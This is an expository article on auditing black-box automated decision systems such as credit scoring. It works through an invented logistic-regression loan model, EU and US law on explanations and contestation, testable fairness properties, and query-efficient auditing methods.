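# Auditing black-box automated decisions with explanations and challenge inputs

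## Explanation, justification and the black-box audit

In a black-box audit, an auditor examines an automated decision system without being able to look inside it. The auditor sends inputs to the system, records the outputs, and works out from them how the system treats people and whether any of that treatment is wrong. Banks use these systems to screen loan applications, employers to sort candidates, and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. The people affected often learn little beyond the result.

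### Models, scores and parties

Most such systems contain a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "grant" and "refuse". *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one for credit. Developers train a model on the records of past borrowers. The model takes an applicant's income, employment, debts and credit history and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold. Because the score is derived from data but the bank chooses the threshold according to how much risk it will accept, an applicant may object to one and not the other.

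The bank is the decision-maker, the institution that acts on the score. The person it acts on is the decision subject, a term Kolářová and Schmude (2026) use in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* for anyone affected by the outcomes of such a system. The auditor may be a regulator, a researcher, a journalist or a firm the bank has hired. An outside developer may also be involved. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that companies that share the work may not know how the system behaves beyond their own part.

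Tajouri and colleagues note that most of these models only make recommendations, and a person or an institution decides. The worked example below assumes that the bank always follows its model. When a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the recommendation, since the decision can be bad even if the model is good.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the model's code, its weights (the numbers that set how much each input counts) or its training data. A query is one input and its output. A model can be a black box because it has too many parameters for anyone to follow or because its owner hides a simple formula, and the two cases look the same from outside.

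### A credit model for worked examples

An invented credit model supplies the numbers from here on. It is a logistic regression, a common and readable kind of model that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. The sum is the log-odds of default: if p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, z, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A z of 0 means an even chance of default, and a positive z means that default is more likely than not. The formula is

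z = −0.5 + 0.9D − 0.6(I − 2) + 0.7P

where D is the number of recent defaults, I is monthly income in thousands of euros, and P is 1 for a postcode whose residents are mostly from a minority and 0 for any other. The bank refuses when z is above 0.

Each recent default multiplies the odds by about 2.5, each extra thousand euros of monthly income cuts them by about 45 per cent, and a postcode with P = 1 doubles them. Such a postcode counts against an applicant as much as earning 1,167 euros less a month (0.7 divided by 0.6, in thousands).

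The applicant earns 2,800 euros a month, has one recent default, and lives in a postcode with P = 1. Her log-odds are −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.48 + 0.7 = 0.62, which corresponds to a default probability of 65 per cent, and the bank refuses the loan.

The formula does not include ethnicity, which is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. It does include the postcode, which is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The reader knows this, but the auditor does not, because the auditor can only submit applications and look at what the system returns.

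### One refused loan, seen four ways

If the applicant asks the bank to explain its decision, she could want any of four different things, and an answer that serves one may be useless for the others.

She may want an explanation of how the bank came to refuse her. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) defined an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They wanted it to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The formula is enough to answer all three. Her default raised z by 0.9 and her postcode raised it by 0.7, while her income above 2,000 euros lowered it by 0.48. With a different postcode and nothing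 else changed, z would have been −0.08 and the bank would have lent to her. A colleague with the same pay and the same default who lives a few streets away, in a different postcode, therefore gets the loan. These answers don't show whether the bank was right to refuse her.

She needs a justification for that. Tajouri and colleagues treat an explanation as a factual account of what happened, which succeeds if the recipient understands it, and a justification as reasons that the person affected could find acceptable. In their loan example, a bank tells an applicant that his income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. He may understand this and still ask who set the level and why. The bank justifies the decision by replying that the policy protects applicants from risks they cannot bear, and that the level is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines.

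An earlier account by Henin and Le Métayer ties justification to an external norm, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues drop that condition and ask whether an argument can persuade the recipient. Henin and Le Métayer's condition is more useful for an audit, because an auditor can test a decision against a norm but has no comparable test for persuasiveness. For auditing purposes, a justification gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a model, is acceptable under a stated standard.

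The phrase "or the use of a model" matters because writers on the subject disagree about what needs justifying. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply the word to the model as a whole and ask whether using it on a given population is defensible. The answer depends partly on whether the model is reliable and partly on whether its use is fair and legitimate. They choose this wide scope for a practical reason. Reliability can only be judged from a model's track record, not from a single decision, and most applicants lack the expertise to check it, so experts have to produce the evidence and assure the public. Kolářová and Schmude allow both uses of the word by distinguishing local justifications, for one person's outcome, from global ones, for the system. The distinction matters to the applicant because the bank's model could have a good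 record over many thousands of borrowers and the bank could still lack any acceptable reason for refusing her.

She may want to contest the refusal, which means demanding that it be revoked because something was wrong with it. Huang and Grote also count requests for review, correction or a fresh run of the procedure as contestation. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the first. Evidence that changing her postcode alone turns the refusal into an approval would very probably trigger a review, but it is hard for her to get. On their account, developers and decision-makers must show that a model is reliable, but the decision subject has to find the error in her own case, and the institution that holds the evidence may not want her to succeed. The evidence may also not exist, and *Record Sufficiency*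 (2026) points out that one cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded.

The applicant may instead want a loan next year. Recourse is what a person could change to get a different decision in future. If her default drops off the record, z falls to −0.28 and she qualifies. If her income rises by 1,034 euros a month, she qualifies with the default still on file. She would also qualify if she moved house. The advice to move is accurate, but it shows a limit of recourse, which takes the bank's rule as given and leaves the applicant to adapt to it. Huang and Grote describe recourse as a cooperative exchange and contestation as an adversarial one. They add that the facts useful for contesting a decision tend to be those a person cannot easily change, such as race or age, so advice that helps her reapply will rarely help her contest the decision.

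*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly distinguishes factual, normative and actionable explanations, and adds institutional explanations, which identify who approved the judgment and who supervises it. In this classification too, giving one kind of explanation does not automatically provide the others.

### Justifiability against transparency

In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons argued that the long debate over whether European data protection law contains a right to explanation was misguided, and that justification should guide the governance of algorithmic decisions. They still saw a role for explanations, but thought their form should depend on who is justifying what to whom.

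In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) start from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. Someone asking for an explanation expects a motivating reason. She usually gets a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact for a model that is not readable in itself. Babic and colleagues regard such accounts as rationalisations that fail to provide the motivating reasons they are meant to give. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons, and people can supply those without examining the model's internal workings.

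Two of their examples are meant to separate trust from understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without a complete account of how it works, because clinical trials and credible institutions support its use. The other example is an imaginary, fully transparent algorithm that ranks patients for donated organs on sensible grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone can see how it works. They also compare reviewing a model to a court appeal, in which the appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not examine the trial judge's private motives. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

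Górski reaches a related position from law. He observes that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during a hearing, yet technical explanations of a credit score often give the customer something similar. A judge also may not simply announce that an expert has settled the matter, so a bank should not justify its decision just by citing a scoring agency. The applicant should get the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

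Much of this is persuasive as an account of what a bank owes its customers, but it is a weaker reason to stop asking how models reach their answers. In the sports car example, the reader rejects the algorithm only because they know its rule about the car. Without that knowledge, a hospital could offer respectable medical reasons for many of the places in the queue. Babic and colleagues concede in their notes that understanding can be enough to produce distrust, and that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. They also allow that a society may hold that race should never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. Good reasons for a result cannot show that a model meets that standard, because the standard concerns how the model computes its answer.

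The refused loan has the same structure. The bank can say that people with a recent default are more likely to default again and that it declines high risks. Many people would accept that reason, and it fits the formula. But an applicant with the same default and income who lives in another postcode gets the loan, so that reason did not decide the case. Tajouri and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a company rejects every job applicant who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires nearby to support the local economy. Such a justification can seem acceptable and still conceal the true reason.

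Other sceptics doubt the right to explanation without proposing a right to justification instead. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but hold that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. They may be correct about the right, but an auditor does not need every applicant to have one, and somebody still has to find out how rare such cases are in a given bank.

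On the opposing side, Huang and Grote cite Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) for the view that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. The running example suggests why someone would insist on this, since any defence of the model as a whole applies equally to the applicant and to her colleague across the postcode line, and so cannot explain why the bank treated them differently. An honest explanation would have to mention the postcode. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) also holds that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters. It advises against uses of AI that leave people merely checking outputs, but accepts that an opaque system in a supporting role can be compatible with explained decisions.

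The two camps disagree more about what applicants should receive than about what auditors should look for. Kolářová and Schmude say a good explanation has a normative part, which states the goals behind a decision, and a descriptive part, which records that the institution kept to them. They argue that if an organisation says its algorithm is race-neutral and a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review. The organisation offers "race-neutral" as a justification, but it is also a factual claim about the model, which an auditor can test with queries alone.

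### The order of an audit

An audit starts with the standard the decisions must meet, because the same postcode term may breach one rule and satisfy another. The auditor then decides what access to ask for and how many queries to send. Next, the auditor fits a simple surrogate model to imitate the bank's answers, measures how closely the two match, and examines explanations of single refusals. The auditor tests suspicions from this work with challenge inputs, such as two applications that differ only in postcode. Before relying on the results, the auditor tries the same methods on models with known faults and checks whether the bank's stated reasons and its answers to the audit are honest. Further checks are needed where a language model explains its own decisions. The people whom the bank refused then receive the findings, which they can use as grounds for having the decision corrected.

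## Choosing the standard a decision must meet

Laws and ethical codes mostly contain statements that an auditor cannot test, so the auditor has to turn them into testable ones before sending any queries. For example, no answer from a bank's model would contradict "the bank must treat applicants fairly". The auditor could replace it with "two applicants who differ only in postcode get the same decision", which one pair of answers can refute. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, note that European laws provide for explaining and challenging automated decisions but give no guidelines for turning those duties into requirements on a system.

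### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, also require either her explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case.

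In many loan refusals, one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. Under a narrower reading, the agency could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition in principle, so an institution can breach it even if nobody has complained.

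The bank in the running example always follows its model, so Article 22 applies. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, and the applicant could then contest the refusal. If an agency had supplied the score, she could also put her questions to the agency.

In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for a breach of Article 22 that queries could not have revealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms the fine of €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says the suspensions fell under Article 22 because no human took part in them. The Dutch authority also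 found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August and ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

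An auditor's queries would return the same answers whether or not a person had reviewed each suspension, so an auditor needs staff records and case files to test for human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes guidance from European regulators that this involvement must be more than "a token review".

The standard also depends on the country and the date. Rijo reports that since 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions for allowing such decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

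### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled a long debate by holding that this amounts to a right to an explanation.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK, after a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the agency should hand over the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced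 under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, to allow checking.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets that requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It added that if the Vienna court confirmed that the score the agency had shown CK differed from the one used to refuse her the contract, the agency had to explain the difference.

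The words "actually applied" matter most to an auditor because they make the explanation a factual claim about the model. If a bank blames a short employment history, but the score stays the same whatever employment history the auditor enters, the explanation is false. Whether a true explanation is complete is harder to tell. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that €1,034 more a month would have got her the loan, or that a different postcode would have. The court did not say which changes an institution must mention.

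The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an institution that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws, such as Austria's, that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

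*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether lawyers think the usual technical explanations would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers selected academics and practitioners who work on law and AI, collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals. Participants considered a bank's fully automated credit decision, made by a model that people cannot read directly, and saw two kinds of explanation. A feature attribution, calculated with a widely used method called SHAP, gives each input feature a number for how much it moved the score. A contrastive explanation shows similar applicants who received the other decision.

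State and colleagues concluded from the participants' responses that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. Views on compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The experts' view of an explanation depended closely on whether it would help a person exercise her rights. The study had too few participants to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers designed it while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. But contrastive explanations are close to what the CJEU later suggested, so a bank might give an explanation in a form that a court accepts and still leave the applicant unable to contest the refusal. Queries that test whether an explanation is true cannot show whether the applicant understands it.

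### Newer duties in Europe, and an older one in the United States

European consumers gained a further right on 20 November 2026, when Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) explains that this right covers any creditworthiness check that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for human intervention and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A bank still has these duties when a loan officer approves each result, because the check only has to involve automated processing.

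Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human helps make. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing creditworthiness.

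In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the act's duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Article 86 kept its date. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and moves most of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that delay doesn't affect it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm A&O Shearman, also says that the remaining provisions apply from August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them.

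The right may still be hard to use before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally has that status yet. They also include the developer's duty to give the bank instructions for using the system. If the bank lost that argument, it would owe applicants an explanation before the developer had to provide the information behind it. It is uncertain how courts would resolve this.

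In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit is older and applies whether or not the decision is automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and the lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A US lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation, whereas the CJEU expects an explanation of how the institution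 used the person's data.

### Five properties that queries can test

These laws and the discrimination law that applies to lending yield five properties that an auditor can test. In the formulas below, x is an application, z(x) is the model's score for it, and x[P = 0] is the same application with P set to 0 and nothing else changed. The bank refuses when z(x) is above 0. If the bank returns only "grant" or "refuse", the auditor learns whether z(x) is above 0 but not its exact value.

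#### No effect of a forbidden feature

For a forbidden feature S,

z(x[S = s]) = z(x[S = t]) for every application x and all values s and t.

Because the claim covers every application, a single counterexample refutes it, while no number of successful queries can fully prove it.

Whether the bank's model passes depends on what the auditor counts as forbidden. If S is ethnicity, the model passes without a query, since the application form has no field for ethnicity. If S is the postcode, the model fails on the applicant's own case, where z falls from 0.62 to −0.08 when P changes from 1 to 0. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based on data about ethnic origin, and lawyers have to say whether it covers a postcode that acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

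#### Like treatment of matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ only in a feature that should not matter. For n such pairs, x and x′, the property is

(number of pairs in which x and x′ get different decisions) / n ≤ ε

where ε is the share of differing pairs that the standard tolerates, often zero. This property concerns decisions, while the previous one concerns scores, and a model can pass this one and fail the other.

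Suppose the auditor sends pairs of applicants with no defaults and an income of €3,000. The score is −1.1 with P = 0 and −0.4 with P = 1. The bank lends to both, so the pairs show no difference in treatment, although the postcode changes the score by 0.7. The postcode changes the decision only for people near the threshold, which means those with incomes between about €1,167 and €2,333 if they have no defaults, or between about €2,667 and €3,833 if they have one. The applicant, on €2,800 with one default, is in the second range. The result therefore depends on which pairs the auditor sends, and the section on generating challenge inputs explains how to build them.

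#### A bounded gap between groups

For two groups, A and B,

|refusal rate in A − refusal rate in B| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest gap the standard allows. The auditor needs to know or estimate who belongs to each group, and needs a set of applicants that resembles the people who really apply.

Equal refusal rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that people in the P = 1 postcodes have heard that the bank is stricter with them, so mostly the better paid among them apply. The bank receives 200 applications, and every applicant has one default. A hundred are from minority applicants in P = 1 postcodes, of whom 70 earn €4,000 and 30 earn €2,800. The other hundred are from majority applicants in P = 0 postcodes, of whom 70 earn €2,800 and 30 earn €2,400. The bank refuses the lower-paid 30 in each group. The refusal rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the model passes a test that compares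 those rates. But it refuses minority applicants who earn €2,800 and accepts majority applicants who earn the same. If the auditor changes only the postcode in each application, the decision changes in 100 of the 200.

Suppose the bank deletes the postcode term. The model then satisfies the first two properties for postcode but fails the third on these same applicants. The bank lends to all the minority applicants and still refuses 30 of the majority applicants, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points. In a population where minority applicants earn less on average, deleting the term could instead leave them with a lower approval rate than majority applicants. The auditor therefore has to decide which property the law requires, since satisfying one can mean violating another.

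The gap can also be measured as a ratio. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when the outcome is rare. Schmude and colleagues describe a French welfare agency that uses a logistic regression to predict benefit fraud. Each year it flags 100,000 of 13 million households for detailed investigation, or fewer than one in a hundred. If such an agency flagged 1.5 per cent of one group and 0.5 per cent of another, the difference would be one percentage point, but the first group would be investigated three times as often. Civil society groups have accused the French system of discriminating against marginalised people. To test that, an auditor would have to specify the groups and the size of gap that would count as discrimination.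 The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed said that explanation and contestation do little good if the policy behind a system is flawed, and none of the five properties tests the policy.

#### Effects in a defensible direction

Some features should push a score in only one direction. For income,

z(x[I = b]) ≤ z(x[I = a]) whenever b is greater than a,

which means that earning more must never raise the estimated risk. For defaults the inequality runs the other way. The weights in the bank's formula have the right signs, so its model passes on both, even though it fails the first property for postcode. A model with no postcode term that treated very high incomes as suspicious would do the reverse.

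This property is based on the idea that a bank should be able to defend how it uses each fact. It helps only where people can agree beforehand which way a fact should count. Most people would accept that a default should count against a borrower, but they may disagree about whether several open credit accounts show experience or strain. If the standard forbids using the postcode, counting it in either direction is indefensible, so the auditor has to rely on the other properties.

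#### Stated reasons that match the model's behaviour

The fifth property compares the bank's explanation with its model. For each feature j, the auditor picks a reference value r, such as no defaults, and calculates

c(j) = z(x) − z(x[j = r])

which is how much the applicant's own value raised her score compared with the reference. The bank's reasons match the model if c(j) is above zero for every reason it states, and if no feature it leaves out has a larger c(j) than one it names. The first condition catches false reasons, and the second catches true but minor reasons that the bank offers in place of major ones.

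With reference values of no defaults, P = 0 and an income of €2,000, the applicant's default contributes 0.9, her postcode 0.7 and her income −0.48. A letter passes if it gives the default as the only reason, but fails if it also gives her income, because her income lowered her score. If the bank names two reasons, the second has to be the postcode. A bank that named the postcode would satisfy this property but still fail the first.

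The references can change the outcome. If the bank compares her with someone earning €4,000, her income contributes 0.72, slightly more than the postcode's 0.7. A letter naming the default and her income now passes, and the explanation omits the postcode even though the model has not changed. Similarly, when testing the other properties, an auditor who saw the answers first could choose a forbidden feature, a tolerance or an expected direction to get a preferred verdict. The auditor should therefore record all these choices, and the legal rule behind each, before sending the first query.

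## Deciding on access, queries and sample size

After recording the standard, the auditor has to agree with the bank on what the model will return, which version the auditor will query, where the test applications will come from, and how many the auditor may send. Poor terms on any of these can cause the audit to miss a fault.

### Terms to agree with the bank

An auditor can learn much more from scores than from "grant" or "refuse" alone. Suppose the auditor receives default probabilities, converts them to log-odds, and knows that the model is a logistic regression on defaults, income and postcode. An application with no defaults, an income of €2,000 and P = 0 gives −0.5. Adding a default gives 0.4, adding €1,000 of income instead gives −1.1, and changing the postcode instead gives 0.2. Subtracting −0.5 from each result gives the three weights, so four queries recover the whole formula.

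The auditor can also measure the postcode's effect from decisions alone, but this takes more queries. For applicants with one default and P = 0, the auditor tests the middle of the possible income range, keeps the half in which refusal turns into approval, and repeats. Ten queries narrow a range of €10,000 to less than €10, at about €2,667. Ten more with P = 1 lead to about €3,833. The difference, roughly €1,167, is the extra monthly income that the bank requires of applicants in those postcodes. Three scores would have given the same figure, and explanations of single decisions (discussed in their own section below) can save further queries.

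The bank also has to keep the same version of the model running throughout the audit. If it installs a new version partway through, different versions may decide the two applications in a matched pair, and the auditor can't then attribute a difference in the decisions to the postcode. The auditor can check for a change by repeating some early queries at the end, but this catches only changes that affect those applications.

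A model swap after the audit is harder to rule out. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes a company that later adopts a different model which gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. In the paper's example, the auditor has queried half of one group. If the company's type of model is flexible enough, the company can change the decisions for the other half and move the gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points. Cryptography is one way to tie a company to a single model. In the protocol of *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the company commits to a model and the other party keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each query and answer. The company then proves that the gap in favourable outcomes over those queries is below an agreed limit.

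An auditor can invent applicants for matched pairs but needs realistic ones to measure a gap between groups, and the company usually holds the records needed to create them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, to see how the quality of such records affects estimates of group gaps. They compared aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Stripping down or anonymising the individual records could raise error rates so much that the estimates became unreliable. Synthetic records have a similar weakness, because the software that generates them can leave out unusual people, who more often belong to minorities. Counts of approvals by group stay more accurate when noise is added, but an auditor cannot use them to query the model.

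Zaccour and colleagues also warn that a company can hand over poor data, claim to have cooperated, and hide its disparities. Before relying on the records, the auditor should ask how the bank selected and altered them.

### How many queries the audit needs

Companies charge for queries or cap them, so the auditor should work out the necessary number before accepting a limit. Suppose that changing the postcode flips the decision for a share p of the bank's applicants. In the running model, these are the people with incomes in the bands near the threshold. If the auditor draws n applicants at random and submits each with both postcodes, the chance that no pair flips is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip, the auditor needs

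(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip, an auditor needs 59 pairs if 5 per cent of pairs flip, 299 if 1 per cent flip, and 2,995 if one in a thousand flips. Each pair uses two queries.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws applicants independently from the population that p describes, that the model stays the same throughout, and that it always gives the same output for the same application. Where the applicants are drawn from matters most, because those inside the bands always produce a flip and those far from the threshold never do. If 59 random pairs produce no flip, the auditor can rule out a flip rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, but not a lower one.

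A flip does not always prove a breach either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The test starts from a legal presumption, for example that the bank complies, and whoever disputes it has to produce evidence. The auditor's threshold for rejecting the presumption determines how often the audit will accuse a compliant bank or clear a non-compliant one.

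If the standard tolerates no flips, one is enough to show a breach. If it tolerates 1 per cent, a bank exactly at that limit has a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one flip in 59 pairs, so an auditor who reacts to a single flip will often accuse it wrongly. Waiting for three flips cuts that risk to about 2 per cent, but a bank that flips 5 per cent of decisions would then go undetected about 43 per cent of the time. Reducing both errors requires sending more pairs.

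Measuring a gap in approval rates takes more queries than finding a flip. With n applicants from each group and approval rates a and b, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n].

The margin is widest when both rates are 50 per cent. In that case, the auditor needs about 770 people per group, or 1,540 queries, to reduce it to 5 percentage points. If both rates are near 10 per cent, about 280 people per group are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed, and a margin of one point can require about 19,200 people per group. These figures assume random samples of equal size, correct information about who belongs to which group, and samples large enough for the normal approximation.

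Past records may not contain enough people. If the bank has only 200 usable applications from minority applicants and their approval rate is near 50 per cent, the margin cannot fall below about 7 points, no matter how many majority applications the auditor adds. Rare outcomes require a smaller margin. The welfare agency flags 1.5 per cent of one group and 0.5 per cent of another, so a margin of 5 points would be useless. Measuring that one-point difference to within half a point takes about 3,000 households per group.

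### Letting each answer guide the next query

The search for the income threshold used few queries because each answer showed where to look next. Yan and Zhang turned this idea into a general method for estimating the gap between groups, which they call active fairness auditing. The auditor has to know what family of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers, and what the applicants look like. The method then runs as follows, where ε is the error the auditor will accept:

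1. List every model in the family.
2. Find the largest and the smallest gap between groups among the models that fit all the answers so far.
3. If these two gaps are at most 2ε apart, stop and report the midpoint, which must lie within ε of the truth.
4. Otherwise, send the application that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, strike out the models that disagree with the answer, and return to step 2.

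No other method without random choices can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case, but choosing the best application in step 4 takes too much computing to be practical. Yan and Zhang therefore provide a randomised version that is practical to run and needs only moderately more queries.

Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to reach a precision of ε. For linear classifiers with d features and normally distributed groups, an active auditor, who chooses each query based on earlier answers, needs on the order of d queries when d is smaller than 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At a precision of 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so active auditing could take fewer queries for a credit model with 20 features. With many thousands of features, it may not reduce the number of queries, since Yan and Zhang prove that random sampling is then close to optimal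 in the worst case.

They tested the method on logistic regressions trained on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about school pupils, with 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, it left the narrowest range of gaps consistent with the answers. A company could later move the gap within that range by swapping in another model that gives the same answers. Active methods generally had a lower average estimation error than random sampling, but none was always best. A later method, *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024), estimates the gap without first reconstructing the model. It also beat random sampling at estimating whether a model treats similar people alike.

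Nobody can list the candidates for a large language model. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, which uses two small language models as stand-ins. The auditor first queries the large model on a few inputs from both groups. Both stand-ins then learn to reproduce the scores received so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as those scores allow and the other as small. If the two gaps are close enough, the auditor reports their midpoint. If not, it queries the large model on the inputs where the stand-ins disagree most, then trains both stand-ins again.

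The gap here is a difference in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group, on a hate speech classifier and on GPT-4.1-mini predicting people's occupations from biographies.

| Audited model | Accepted error in the AUC gap | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
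|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row comes from a classifier that the researchers deliberately made severely biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. The gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were between 0.02 and 0.045, so even the stricter error is as large as the smallest gap. On that model, BAFA did worse than the simpler methods for roughly the first 100 queries. The range between the stand-ins was also a less reliable guide, because they differ in design from the model they imitate.

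Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training requires a lot of computing power, which independent auditors often lack. Auditing a bank is also difficult because BAFA's AUC gap requires the correct answer for every case, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor would have to adapt the method to use approval rates, which can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid.

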